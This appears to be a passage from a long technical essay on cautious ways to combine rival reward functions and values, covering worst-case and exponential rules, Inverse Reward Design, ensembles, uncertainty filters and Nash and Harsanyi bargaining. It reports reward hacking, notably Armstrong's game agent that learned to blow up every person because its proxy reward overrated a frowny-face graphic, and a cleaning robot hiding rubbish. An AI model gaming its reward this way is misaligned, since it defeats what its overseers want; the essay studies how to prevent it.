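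Hahami and colleagues imagine an adversary who can change the probabilities of the possible rewards. The adversary minimizes the expected reward plus a penalty, which is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new probability distribution is from the original. To do this, the adversary multiplies the probability of each reward r by exp(−r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Substituting these new probabilities into the expected reward plus the penalty gives the exponential formula.

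With scores of 5 and −3 and β = 10, the adversary shifts the probabilities from half and half to 31 and 69 percent. The expected reward falls from 1 to about −0.52, and the penalty for changing the probabilities adds about 0.74, which gives the total of 0.22 in the table above. If the penalty is very heavy, the adversary leaves the probabilities alone and the result is the average. If it is close to zero, all the probability goes to the lowest reward and the result is the minimum. If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution, the second-order form is exact, so the variance rule is correct with a multiplier of 1/(2β).

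The same paper contains a second derivation with the opposite result. It treats exp(r/β) as the probability that an answer is a good one, after shifting the rewards so that none is above zero. Averaging that probability over the possible rewards and converting back gives

+β log E[exp(r/β)]

which is never below the average. In the example it is 1.78, so here disagreement makes the plan look better. Hahami and colleagues call this the correct Bayesian use of an uncertain reward model under that assumption, if there is no concern about robustness. The caution in the first derivation therefore comes from the adversary, and uncertainty alone doesn't produce it. This supports Armstrong's point that anyone who wants a conservative rule needs a reason for it. In language-model training there is a good one, since the model is itself searching for the reward models' mistakes.

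The derivation assumes a reward model that outputs a probability distribution, while standard ones output a single number. It also assumes that the spread of that distribution matches the model's actual error. Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the penalty on the adversary and the penalty that keeps the language model close to its original behaviour. They say they did this for simplicity, and the two values could differ.

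The paper reports no experiments, only an illustration in which ten reward models score a suspicious answer, eight of them high and two low. Hahami and colleagues recommend the second-order form for small ensembles, even though it falls below the lowest score in this illustration when β is small. They calculate that with five reward models, the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71 percent. Citing earlier experiments by others, they report that the minimum can do worse than the average when the ensemble is too small or its members are too alike.

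The second-order form probably fits rival extrapolations of a value less well than it fits reward models. Extrapolations to happy humans and extrapolations to videos of happy humans give very different scores to a world full of videos, so the scores form two clusters, as in the illustration with the ten models. The exact formula handles clusters, but an AI that extrapolates values may have no original behaviour to stay close to, in which case its training provides no basis for choosing β.

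In *Reward splintering for AI design*, Armstrong suggests first giving the AI a deliberately over-conservative rule, such as the smooth minimum that the exponential family provides, because losing even one part of what people value could be very bad. After learning more about people's preferences, the AI could move to a rule that fits them better. He also proposes a way to detect when caution is necessary. The AI takes the best attainable score on each candidate, weights it by how simple the candidate is and how well it fits the training data, adds up the results, and subtracts the best score attainable on the weighted mixture. If the weights add up to one, the difference is the smallest average regret that any policy can achieve. It is zero if a single policy can satisfy every candidate, as when an agent in CoinRun collects the coin on its way to the right-hand wall. With equal weights and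 normalised scores, it is 0.5 for the AI that has to divide its resources between humans and videos.

### A robot that avoids lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) is an early use of the worst-case rule on rival reward functions. In its example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function that works well on her training maps, which contain no lava. The robot treats this function as evidence about what she wants. On those maps, a reward function that penalises lava leads to the same behaviour as one that ignores it, so the robot considers both equally likely. It samples a set of reward functions that fit the evidence and takes the path whose lowest score across the set is highest.

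The test maps were 5 percent lava. In the simpler experiments, where the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, it avoided the lava reliably. In one of these, it had two sensors that had always agreed in training. On lava, one sensor now indicated the target and the other indicated grass, and the robot went to the real target, where both indicated the target. In a harder version, the robot had no indicator for lava, only 50 numbers describing each square. It still avoided lava if Alice had based her reward on those numbers, but did less well if she had based it on a classifier that sorted squares into dirt, grass and target. In that case, the robot had the harder task of finding a reward function on the raw numbers that matched behaviour planned from the classifier's labels, and it also had to estimate how uncertain that function was.

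Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared a robot that looks for the worst reward function over the whole path with one that looks for the worst at each step. Suppose a path has two steps, and R1 scores them 1 and −1 while R2 scores them −1 and 1. Both candidates give the whole path zero, so the minimum is zero. Taking the minimum at each step gives −1 twice, for a total of −2, which is lower than either candidate's score. Despite this extra pessimism, the step-by-step method was substantially more robust in the tests. The researchers think this is because the robot has only a limited sample of reward functions. The step-by-step method works if one sampled function penalises lava and another penalises some other terrain, whereas the whole-path method needs a single function that gets the worst case right for every terrain at once.

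They also found that the minimum is meaningless without a baseline. Suppose two reward functions score one action 10 and 4, and a second action 5 and 5. If we shift each function so that the second action scores zero, the first scores 5 and −1. Its minimum is −1, so the second action wins. If we shift them so that the first action scores zero instead, the second scores −5 and 1, so the first wins. The rule chooses the baseline action unless every reward function scores the other higher.

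Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three baselines: the robot's starting position, the average features it would have met in training, and a measure of how much reward the available paths offer overall. The training average worked best, they believe, because the test maps were still similar enough to the training maps for the robot to find a familiar kind of path. They expect the best baseline to vary with the situation. The training average is therefore a weak basis for an AI whose surroundings have changed so much that its old values no longer determine what it should do.

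A robot that plans this way avoids everything unfamiliar, including things that Alice would want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and expect that asking the designer further questions will be essential. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a later paper on the same approach, describes the aim as choosing actions whose rewards have low variance across the sampled functions. An action can have low variance because every function gives it a very low reward, so the robot also has to consider how high the rewards are.

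### When the candidates are exact opposites

The baseline matters most when two candidates are directly opposed. Suppose the AI controls a quantity y, and the candidates' scores are R1 = y and R2 = −y. The scores sum to zero for every y, so an AI that adds them has no preference. If it is even slightly more confident in R1, it pushes y as high as it can. The log-sum rule doesn't help, because at every y at least one score is zero or negative and its logarithm is undefined. The minimum of y and −y is highest at y = 0, so the worst-case rule leaves y at its default of 0.

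The exponential rule also gives y = 0 if the candidates have equal weights, but y shifts gradually toward the more probable candidate as the weights diverge. If R1 has a probability of 60 percent, the best y is about 0.2β.

Minimax regret does not depend on the default. If the AI can set y anywhere from −1 to 3, the two regrets are 3 − y and 1 + y. Setting y = 1, the middle of the range, makes the larger regret as small as possible. If the AI later became able to raise y to 7, it would move to y = 3.

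Whether returning to the default is safe depends on what the default is. Armstrong's engineered species, whose members strongly want to be slaves and don't enjoy it, leads to two opposed candidates. One rewards giving these beings the life they want, and the other rewards sparing them a life they don't enjoy. If both are measured from the number of beings in servitude when the AI starts work, the worst-case rule keeps that number unchanged. If nobody has created the species yet, the number stays at zero, which most people would accept. But if a company has already bred a million of them and put them to work, the same rule with the same candidates keeps a million beings in servitude.

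The default may even require the AI to do harm. In *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so*, Armstrong discusses two test environments from the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna's work on side effects. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a person who ordered it, and the agent should leave the belt alone. In the other, the belt carries a vase that will smash at the end, and the agent should take the vase off. No rule about staying close to the default can get both right without some idea of what sushi and vases mean to people.

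Armstrong proposed that the agent learn this from what usually happens. People tend to eat the sushi they order, and they rarely put precious vases on unsafe conveyor belts. The proposal assumes that the world is already going adequately without the agent. For Armstrong's AI surgeon, which keeps its patients' pain at the usual level, let y be the relief beyond what is normal after an operation. One candidate rewards relief, the other rewards a typical recovery, and the worst-case rule again returns y = 0. A human surgeon achieves this by operating in the ordinary way, but an AI whose operations would leave patients with hardly any pain can achieve it only by hurting them.

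## Experiments with cautious combinations of rewards

Armstrong built a small computer game in which an agent learns the wrong goal, constructs a rival to it, and then acts on a cautious combination of the two. Few other experiments apply conservative rules to rival extrapolations of a single value. Most combine several goals that people hold at the same time, or several noisy estimates of one goal.

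In the game *Humans*, people fleeing danger enter the screen from the left. The player scores a point for each person who walks off on the right, and a yellow bar at the top grows with every rescue. People mill about when an obstacle blocks their way, and they die if they take too long to get out.

The player has two keys. Pressing "d" makes the rightmost person drill through the obstacle in front of them. Pressing "e" makes that person explode, which clears some nearby blocks but kills the person and anyone close by. Exploding is almost never a good move, so a large yellow frowny face appears over the score bar to remind a human player of the mistake. The best strategy is to drill each time someone reaches an obstacle, though pressing "d" all the time is nearly as good.

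### How the agent went wrong

A person played several levels well, and each rescue in the recordings was labelled as a reward. The agent learned a proxy reward function, Rp, from the ten frames before and after each rescue. Rp recognised rescues almost perfectly in recordings that weren't used for training.

But at every rescue, a person disappears at the right-hand edge of the screen and the yellow bar grows. Armstrong made artificial images to separate the two. Rp responded much more often when the bar grew and nobody left than when somebody left and the bar stayed still, so it had mostly learned the bar, the simpler of the two features.

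This caused no problems until the agent began to play. An explosion brings up the frowny face, which is meant to warn human players against blowing people up, and the face spreads a large patch of yellow across the score bar. Rp gave this a higher score than a real rescue, and the high score lasted longer. An agent trained on Rp therefore learned to press "e" wildly and blew up everyone, while an agent trained on the true score saved most of the people in each level.

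### How the agent built a rival goal

The agent then looked for signs that Rp was wrong. It collected the highest-scoring frames from its own play while maximising Rp and from the human's recordings. It divided both collections into levels 0 to 9 and levels 10 to 19, which gave four sets of about 400 images each, and trained a classifier to tell the sets apart. The classifier separated the agent's frames from the human's in its first pass through the data, but took longer to separate the earlier levels from the later ones. The situations in which the agent was rewarded therefore differed more from the human's than the earlier levels differed from the later ones.

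This difference is only a warning, because the agent might have discovered a better way to save people. The agent could have shown a person both sets of frames and asked whether both deserved a reward. Armstrong wanted to see how far the agent could get without help, so it instead trained a new reward function on the original recordings and 720 of its own high-scoring frames, which it labelled as unrewarded. The result, Rc (c for corrected), is roughly what the reward would be if Rp were mistaken. An agent that maximised Rc learned to press "d" all the time. The classifier couldn't easily tell this agent's high-scoring frames from the human's.

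### Five ways to combine the two

Armstrong trained agents on five combinations of Rp and Rc. Two were worst-case rules. One takes the lower of the two rewards at every moment and adds up the results, and the other takes the lower of the two totals for a whole game. The remaining three were weighted sums of normalised totals. If Vp and Vc are the totals that a policy earns on Rp and Rc, and Vp* and Vc* are the totals that the best policy for each would earn, such a sum can be written as

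w × Vp/Vp* + Vc/Vc*

with w equal to 1, 2 or 1/2.

To illustrate the results with invented numbers, suppose a level has ten people, and the agent either saves or blows up each of them. Saving a person earns 1 on both reward functions, while blowing a person up earns 10 on Rp and 0 on Rc. Saving everyone then scores 10 on each, and blowing everyone up scores 100 on Rp and 0 on Rc.

| Rule | Save all ten | Blow up all ten | Armstrong's result |
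|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, either version | 10 | 0 | Close to the best policy |
| Sum with Rc counted double | 2.1 | 1 | Almost as good |
| Sum with equal weights | 1.1 | 1 | In the middle, with large swings |
| Sum with Rp counted double | 1.2 | 2 | Disastrous |

In this example, the equal-weight sum scores saving everyone and exploding everyone almost equally. If an explosion earns k times as much as a rescue on Rp, saving everyone leads by only 1/k, so the margin shrinks as Rp overrates explosions more. A little noise in the learned rewards could change which option the agent prefers. Armstrong found that training on this mixture was unstable because the two options competed with each other.

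The log-sum rule wasn't among the five, but it would probably have done badly on the same numbers. If the agent saves h people and blows up the rest, Rp totals 100 − 9h and Rc totals h. The log-sum rule maximizes the product h × (100 − 9h), which is 100 when the agent saves all ten people but 276 when it saves six and blows up four. The rule never lets Rc fall to zero, but the resulting policy still isn't cautious, because the rule is designed to give each candidate a share and one of the candidates here rewards blowing people up.

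Minimax regret does even worse, at least before normalisation. Saving everyone scores 90 points below the best attainable score on Rp, so minimising the maximum regret means saving one person and blowing up nine.

The worst-case rule for whole games also depends on the units of the rewards. It saves everyone in the example because a rescue earns the same on Rp as on Rc. If we divide Rp by ten, so that both candidates have a best total of 10, the rule saves five people and blows up five. The moment-by-moment version still saves all ten, because an explosion earns nothing on Rc and a rescue earns something on both. This fits the results of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, whose lava-avoiding robot was also more robust when it considered the worst-case reward at each step.

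### Why the game suits the worst-case rule

The agent built Rc by assuming that Rp was wrong and labelling the states Rp scored highest as bad. Rc therefore matches Rp on the rescues in the recordings and gives low scores to whatever Rp overrated. In the invented numbers, Rc is never higher than Rp, so the worst-case rule, which takes the lower of the two, always uses Rc, and Rp has no effect.

The worst-case rules thus succeeded in the game mostly because of Rc, which led to nearly the best policy on its own. Happy humans and videos of happy humans are a harder pair of candidates to combine, because each scores higher than the other on some outcomes and a worst-case rule has to find a compromise between them.

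The same procedure would also reject a good discovery. Suppose the game had a third key that opened a tunnel, let five people out at once, and made the bar jump further than it ever did in the recordings. An agent that maximised Rp would use the tunnel constantly. Its high-scoring frames would look unlike the human's, so it would label them as unrewarded, and a worst-case agent would probably go back to drilling. Comparing frames cannot distinguish the tunnel from the frowny face. Armstrong acknowledges that an unfamiliar way of scoring may be a clever way to earn more of the true reward, and this possibility is a strong reason to ask a person at that point.

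### A rerun of the game

A commenter on Armstrong's experiment copied his code and used two kinds of artificial frame to test what Rc had learned. In the first kind, the bar grows but nobody is saved. In the second, somebody is saved but the bar stays frozen. A reward function that had learned to value rescues would score the first kind low and the second high.

| Reward function | Bar grows, nobody saved | Somebody saved, bar frozen |
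|---|---|---|
| Rp | 0.578 | Near 0 |
| Rc, trained with negative examples | 0.597 | Near 0 |

The negative examples had changed the agent's behavior but not its concept of a rescue. Rc still treated growth of the bar as necessary and sufficient for a reward, and had learned only that the frowny face doesn't count. The commenter varied the number of negative examples from none to Armstrong's 720 and got the same pattern each time.

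The likely reason is that the negative examples all came from games the agent had played. In those games the bar grows whenever someone is saved, so no frame shows a rescue without that growth. The commenter concluded that negative examples can remove a hack but can't teach a concept.

Positive examples worked better. The commenter redrew some rescue frames so that the bar stayed still, and labelled them as rewarded. As few as 40 of these raised the response to rescues with a frozen bar above zero. They also cut the response to the bar alone from 0.516 to 0.191 on levels the model hadn't seen, although none of the added frames showed the bar growing by itself. Once some rewarded frames have no growing bar, the network must use another feature that all the rewarded frames share, and the departing person is the obvious one.

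This is a single informal rerun, but it changes how much Armstrong's result can show. Rp and Rc disagree about frowny faces, but neither represents the goal of saving people. The agent saved people because that was the only way to make the bar grow in this game. If a bug let the agent lengthen the bar directly, both reward functions would probably reward that, and so would all five combinations.

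The remedy also required knowledge that the agent didn't have. The commenter redrew the frames because he or she knew that the bar was the wrong feature, but Armstrong's method is purely syntactic, meaning that nobody tells the agent which features matter.

### Gains, losses and thresholds

Other experiments test conservative rules on several objectives that are all legitimate. In *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022) compared several such rules in simple grid worlds, where an agent moves between squares. Some tasks came from earlier research on agents that must do a job without causing side effects, and others from research on balancing two needs.

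Smith and colleagues' main proposal is split-function exp-log loss aversion, or SFELLA. The agent transforms each objective's score x, using log(x + 1) for gains and 1 − exp(−x) for losses, and then adds the results. They wanted a rule that would improve the worst-off objective first but still respond to gains elsewhere. They also wanted it to keep the sign of every score, so that the agent could compare an action with doing nothing.

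They tried three other functions. Exponential loss aversion (ELA) uses 1 − exp(−x) for both gains and losses. A linear-exponential version (LELA) adds x to that, so that large gains keep their full value. The squared-error rule (SEBA) leaves the main task's score unchanged and replaces each safety score, which can't be above zero, with minus its square. The table compares how much each function changes for a one-point gain and a one-point loss.

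| Function | Gain from 5 to 6 | Loss from −1 to −2 |
|---|---|---|
| SFELLA | 0.15 | 4.67 |
| ELA | 0.004 | 4.67 |
| LELA | 1.00 | 5.67 |
| SEBA | 1 (main task) | 3 (safety) |

SFELLA and ELA penalise the loss equally, but ELA adds almost nothing for the gain. An earlier method called MORE uses −exp(−x), which is ELA shifted down by one, so it has the same weakness. In a simple foraging task, SFELLA and MORE performed about equally well. The researchers then added a new resource that didn't run out. As expected from the slopes, SFELLA collected more of this resource than MORE did and gave up very little of the old one.

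The other comparison was with a thresholded method, which first brings the safety objective up to a set level and then maximises the main task. In earlier research, agents with such thresholds sometimes stopped doing anything useful during learning, when the risk of breaching the threshold seemed too high. SFELLA learned faster than the thresholded method on three of four tasks, but its final performance was the same.

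SFELLA also performed relatively well when the researchers changed the scale of the objectives, partly because of its formula. If every score is ten times larger, a gain from 5 to 6 becomes a gain from 50 to 60, which is worth 0.18 under SFELLA instead of 0.15. Under ELA, the value of the same gain falls from 0.004 to practically nothing. But SFELLA is extremely sensitive to the scale of losses. A loss from −1 to −2 becomes a loss from −10 to −20, and the penalty rises from 4.67 to about 485 million. One objective in the wrong units could therefore determine everything the agent does.

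None of these experiments tests what happens when one objective is a mistaken extrapolation. A designer who gives an agent one objective for the job and another for avoiding damage wants both, so a balance between them is a success by definition. In *Humans*, however, one of the two objectives being balanced would be exploding people. Smith and colleagues suggest that using several objectives might protect against Goodharting, because no single measure would be under all the optimization pressure. They expect this protection only if the measures are somewhat uncorrelated, and they left the idea for later work.

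### Several estimates of one reward

Ensembles of reward models address estimation errors. The members of an ensemble learn to predict the same human judgements and differ only by chance, so if just one of them gives an answer a very high score, that score is probably a mistake. In 2023, researchers trained language models using conservative rules for combining the scores of an ensemble. The rules reduced the exploitation of reward models' mistakes but didn't eliminate it, because the members of an ensemble often made the same mistakes. Ensembles whose members were separately pretrained (pretraining is the long first stage of a language model's training) did better than those whose members differed only in the final stage.

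Armstrong's game has the same problem on a small scale. He estimated Rp more than once, and every estimate rewarded the frowny face, but only some rewarded the explosion itself. An ensemble of these estimates with a worst-case rule would stop rewarding the explosion, since at least one member gives it a low score. But it would still reward the face, which appears with every explosion, so the agent would still have a reason to blow people up. A reward function deliberately trained to disagree eventually changed the agent's behaviour.

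*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a more recent method, which uses a filter to reduce the effect of a reward as either of two measures of uncertainty grows. The first is the spread among several networks in the agent that each estimate the total reward that will follow from an action. The second is the spread among the scores that people give each action, though the tests used three simulated annotators instead of people. The designer sets how strongly the filter reacts to each measure.

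Singha reports up to 93.6 percent fewer incidents of reward hacking than with nine other methods, with the largest reduction in grid worlds. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward. Further tests used two simulated robots, one that hops and one that walks. When Singha added random noise of 10 to 30 percent to the annotators' scores, safety violations stayed close to zero with the filter but rose almost in proportion to the noise under the other methods. Singha also proves that learning with the filter always converges to a single set of estimates, though this doesn't mean the estimates are close to what people want.

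The method depends on an explicit assumption that the expected error in the reward is no larger than some increasing function of the two spreads. This means that where the networks agree with each other and the annotators do too, the reward has to be roughly right. One of Singha's examples shows how this could fail. A cleaning robot that is rewarded for visible cleanliness might hide the rubbish instead of throwing it away. If three annotators see only the tidy room, they may all give it 9 out of 10, so the spread is zero. Suppose the robot also cleans an oven in an unusual way, and the annotators give it 5, 7 and 9. The filter will discount the score for the oven but not the score for the hidden rubbish.

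The noise test doesn't cover this case, because random noise makes annotators disagree, and disagreement is what the filter measures. A harder test would add the same three points to every annotator's score for one bad action, which leaves the spread unchanged. The formal set-up has the same gap, because it treats the annotations as noisy samples of the proxy reward. More samples would give a better estimate of the proxy but wouldn't show how far the proxy is from the true reward.

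Both the ensembles and Singha's filter therefore test conservative rules on noisy estimates of one reward. They are evidence that being cautious where estimates disagree helps when the errors vary between estimates. But they are little help in deciding whether an AI should make happy humans or videos of happy humans, because in that case the estimates might all agree and still follow the wrong extrapolation.

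### Errors that every candidate shares

Suppose that reward model i gives an answer the score

q + s + ei

where q is the answer's real quality, s is an error that all the models make, and ei is an error of model i alone. The difference between two models' scores is e1 − e2, so s cancels out, and no measure of disagreement can detect it. The average score is q + s plus the average of the individual errors. The lowest score is q + s plus the lowest of them. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement changes only the part that depends on the individual errors, so s is still there in full.

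Models that learn from the same data can acquire such an error in many ways. If the people who compared answers tended to prefer lists, every model can learn to overrate lists. If none of the comparisons covered a certain kind of answer, all the models have to extrapolate, and networks with the same design and starting point tend to extrapolate in similar ways. Adding more models of the same kind won't help with either problem.

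Optimisation makes the shared error more important. Suppose q, s and each ei vary independently from answer to answer, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of one. A system draws 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. The table shows how much each component contributes to that answer's score, on average.

| Reward models | Real quality | Shared error | Average individual error |
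|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.87 | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| 5 | 2.19 | 2.19 | 0.44 |
| Unlimited | 2.29 | 2.29 | 0 |

A perfect judge would find an answer with a quality of about 3.24. Going from one model to five improves the chosen answer, but even with an unlimited number of models its quality stays well below that. Adding models also increases the shared error in the chosen answer. With one model, a third of the winning score comes from that model's individual mistakes. An ensemble averages those mistakes away, so the search selects more strongly for both quality and the shared error.

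Rival extrapolations can all fail to represent the same value, which is the counterpart of a shared error. Rp and Rc both responded to the bar, but in the rerun both barely responded to a rescue when the bar was frozen. Suppose the agent can either lengthen the bar by a trick that saves nobody or save one person while the bar is broken. If the true goal is to save people, the rescue is worth 1 and the trick is worth 0. If the true goal is to lengthen the bar, these values are reversed. The recordings are the same in both cases, so an agent that has only the recordings behaves the same way in both. Either option is completely wrong in one case, and choosing at random gives the agent an even chance of being wrong in each.

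In 2017, researchers proved more generally that an agent whose observed reward may be corrupt can't be sure of doing well without some assumption about how that reward relates to the true one. They also showed that Bayesian agents that try to allow for the corruption can still do almost as badly as possible, even under strong simplifying assumptions. The agent needs evidence from cases where the two goals differ. The rerun suggests that 40 redrawn frames could be enough in a simple game, provided someone knows what to redraw.

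## Combining the values of different people and different moral views

An AI that serves many people has to combine their values even if each person is sure of their own. Ri is now the score of an outcome under person i's values. The formulas stay the same, but the reason for using them changes. Later evidence may show that one of two conflicting readings of a person's wish was wrong, but two people who disagree both still count whatever the AI learns. The reason to give each of them something is therefore fairness more than uncertainty.

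Armstrong treats extrapolating values and combining them as separate problems. When he announced his company, Aligned AI, a commenter objected that combining values looked like the fragile part of the plan. Several impossibility results apply to it, and the commenter recalled that even checking whether a set of preferences can be exploited through a series of bad trades is computationally intractable. Armstrong replied that he had written about the theoretical difficulties himself, but that combining values is much easier in practice and can be done by putting everyone's utilities on some not-too-unreasonable scale, adding them and maximising the sum. He also pointed out that extrapolation has uses that don't involve combining anyone's values, such as defining an AI with little power or impact. The commenter doubted that the two problems are so separate, because one person's values, once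 extrapolated, may conflict in many of the ways that several people's do. That doubt seems justified, since units and zero points already cause trouble with two readings of a single wish.

### Acting only where people agree

The best-known proposal for combining a whole society's values leaves many conflicts unresolved. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they want to be, and had grown up closer together. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's "volition" is to have box B.

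Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how much to trust such an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is how much the person's wishes contradict each other, as with someone who would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now.

People's wishes cohere where many people strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and others don't strongly disagree. This is not a majority vote, since a strong, clear preference in 10 percent of humanity might cancel a slight, muddled one in 60 percent. The AI acts on the wishes that cohere and otherwise keeps options open. If the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it calls a programmer or shuts itself down rather than guessing. A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives an easy case. The AI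 should prevent people from being turned into paperclips, since nearly everyone would object, but it shouldn't interfere with pizza toppings, which people may never agree on.

In Yudkowsky's scheme, preventing something also requires less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. The log-sum rule lacks this asymmetry. If the scores are proportional to resources and the cheesecake goal has a weight of 80 percent, the rule allocates 80 percent of all resources to cheesecake.

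The AI can't always hold back, however. If two people are thirsty and the AI can fetch only one kind of juice, staying out of the dispute leaves both thirsty. Arbital proposes that the AI look for a juice both people like. Failing that, it should find one that one person likes and the other doesn't mind, and toss a coin to decide whose preference wins. This is already a loose rule for combining preferences.

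Yudkowsky changed his mind about the rules for coherence within two days of writing them and decided they were optional. His reason was that if a system requires compromise on everything, it is almost impossible to reach a compromise on dropping that requirement.

### Nash's bargaining solution

Bargaining theory deals with parties who want different things but can all gain from a deal. Write di for party i's score at the disagreement point, where the talks fail. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that two parties should settle on the option that maximises

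(R1 − d1) × (R2 − d2)

With more parties, the product has more factors. If every di is zero, the factors are the scores themselves, so the log-sum rule is Nash's bargaining solution with the disagreement point at zero.

Nash showed that no other solution meets four conditions:

1. *Efficiency.* No other option is better for one party without being worse for another.
2. *Symmetry.* If the parties are in mirror-image positions, they get the same.
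3. *Independence of scale.* Changing the unit or zero of one party's scores, including its di, doesn't change the choice.
4. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* Removing options that the parties would not have chosen doesn't change the choice, provided that the disagreement point stays where it is.

An example shows why these conditions select the option with the highest product. Suppose three plans score (10, 0), (7, 70) and (0, 100) for two people, and the AI can also choose between plans by lottery. The second plan has the highest product, 490, and no lottery beats it. Condition 3 lets us divide the first person's scores by 7 and the second person's by 70, which turns the plans into (1.43, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1.43). No plan or lottery now has a total score above 2. Imagine a larger set containing every pair of non-negative scores that add up to 2 or less. This set stays the same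 if the two people swap scores, so conditions 1 and 2 select (1, 1). By condition 4, the choice stays the same when we remove the imaginary options, so the AI chooses the second plan.

The argument doesn't determine where to place the zero, because condition 3 moves the disagreement point along with the scores. When a union bargains with an employer, the disagreement point can be what each side would get if there were a strike. There is no equivalent outcome when "make humans happy" conflicts with "make videos of happy humans", so a designer has to invent one.

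The result also depends on which deals people can make. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* describes Alice and Bob dividing some tokens, where the Nash solution gives each of them half. Suppose there are 100 tokens, each worth one dollar to Alice and three to Bob. An even split is worth 50 dollars to Alice and 150 to Bob. If Bob takes all the tokens and pays Alice 100 dollars, she gets 100 dollars and he nets 200, so both do better. An AI that bargains for people over one resource at a time could miss many such deals.

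### Bargaining between moral theories

The parties can also be moral theories. Someone who is 75 percent confident that eating meat is permissible, and 25 percent confident that it is seriously wrong, has two theories to reconcile. Following the more likely theory ignores how much is at stake, and the choice can change if the person splits one theory into two versions. Maximising expected moral value brings back the problems of finding common units and of theories with extreme stakes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability and the delegates negotiate.

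Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, made the idea precise with a weighted version of Nash's solution:

(R1 − d1)^p1 × (R2 − d2)^p2

Here p1 and p2 are the probabilities of the theories. With the disagreement point at zero, this is the weighted log-sum rule. Splitting a theory into two identical copies doesn't change the result, as long as its probability is divided between them, because R^0.2 × R^0.3 = R^0.5.

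Suppose there are only two options, A and B, and the theories disagree about which is better. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that if the disagreement point is the worst outcome by each theory's standard, the solution is a lottery that selects A with probability p1. The arithmetic is the same as for dividing resources by weight. The diner in the example would eat meat three times out of four, at random. These odds stay the same whether the second theory treats eating meat as a trivial fault or as an atrocity, which is hard to accept. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that a method that never compares units across theories will have difficulty accounting for relative stakes.

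The result is more attractive when a good compromise is available. In one of their examples, three options score (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) under two theories. The formula selects the middle option outright as long as each theory has a probability of at least 30 percent. If the first theory has 75 percent, the solution is a lottery that gives the middle option a 5/6 chance and the first theory's favourite a 1/6 chance. Maximising expected value would select the first theory's favourite for certain, because its expected value is 0.75 and the middle option's is 0.7.

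The outcome also depends on whether the theories bargain over each decision separately or over all of them together. Suppose two equally probable theories face two decisions. On the first decision, the first theory gains 10 points if it prevails and the second gains 1 if it prevails. On the second decision, these numbers are reversed. If the theories bargain separately, a coin toss settles each decision, so each theory expects 5.5 points in total. If they bargain jointly, each prevails where it has more at stake, and both get 10. Joint bargaining is clearly better here, and it restores some sensitivity to stakes, but it needs the same hard-to-find probabilities as broad normalisation.

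In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining worse than at least one version of expected value. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they leave open whether bargaining is better or worse than expected value when the units come from the structure of each theory's scores, as they do in variance normalisation.

Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) proposes a simpler scheme, which gives each theory a share of a person's resources equal to its probability and then lets the theories' representatives bargain. In the simplest cases, the weighted log-sum rule produces the same shares without assuming them. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* also recommends a parliamentary approach for AI alignment, starting from the idea that evolutionary explanations of our values may give us reason to change some of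 those values.

### Harsanyi's theorem and a fair lottery

The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 that conflicts with the log-sum rule. Diffractor, in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, summarises it roughly as follows. Several people have utility functions R1 to Rn, and someone wants to combine them into a collective goal U. Whenever everyone finds option x at least as good as option y, U should rank x at least as high as y. Then U must have the form

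U = b + a1·R1 + a2·R2 + … + an·Rn

where b is a constant and none of the weights a1 to an is negative. The theorem also assumes that the individuals and the collective all judge a gamble by its expected value.

The straight-line form follows from how U must rank lotteries. A fair lottery between an outcome that scores (9, 1) and one that scores (1, 9) gives each person an expected score of 5. Both people are therefore indifferent between the lottery and a sure outcome that scores (5, 5), so U must rank the two equally. U's value for the lottery is the average of U(9, 1) and U(1, 9), so U(5, 5) must equal that average. The same reasoning applies to any two outcomes and any odds, so U can't curve anywhere. The log-sum does curve, since it is log(25) at (5, 5) but log(9) at both (9, 1) and (1, 9).

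Now suppose that the alternative to the lottery is a sure option that scores (4, 4). There are two ways to apply the log-sum rule, with opposite results:

| Option | Average of the logs | Logs of the averages | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure option (4, 4) | 2.77 | 2.77 | 8 |
| Fair lottery | 2.20 | 3.22 | 10 |
| (9, 1) or (1, 9) for certain | 2.20 | 2.20 | 10 |

Averaging the logs selects the sure option, although both people expect to do better from the lottery. It would do so even if the sure option gave each of them only 3.1. One possible defence is that the lottery is certain to leave somebody with a score of 1. *Total utilitarianism is fine* rejects defences of this kind because a utility function already includes a person's attitude to risk. If Alice disliked the gamble, her utilities for its outcomes would be different, and she would no longer expect 5 from it.

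This objection works only if the scores come from people's choices between gambles. If R1 just counts happy humans, nobody has said that an even chance of nine or one happy humans is as good as five for certain. If the real utilities are log(R1) and log(R2), the average of the logs satisfies Harsanyi's theorem.

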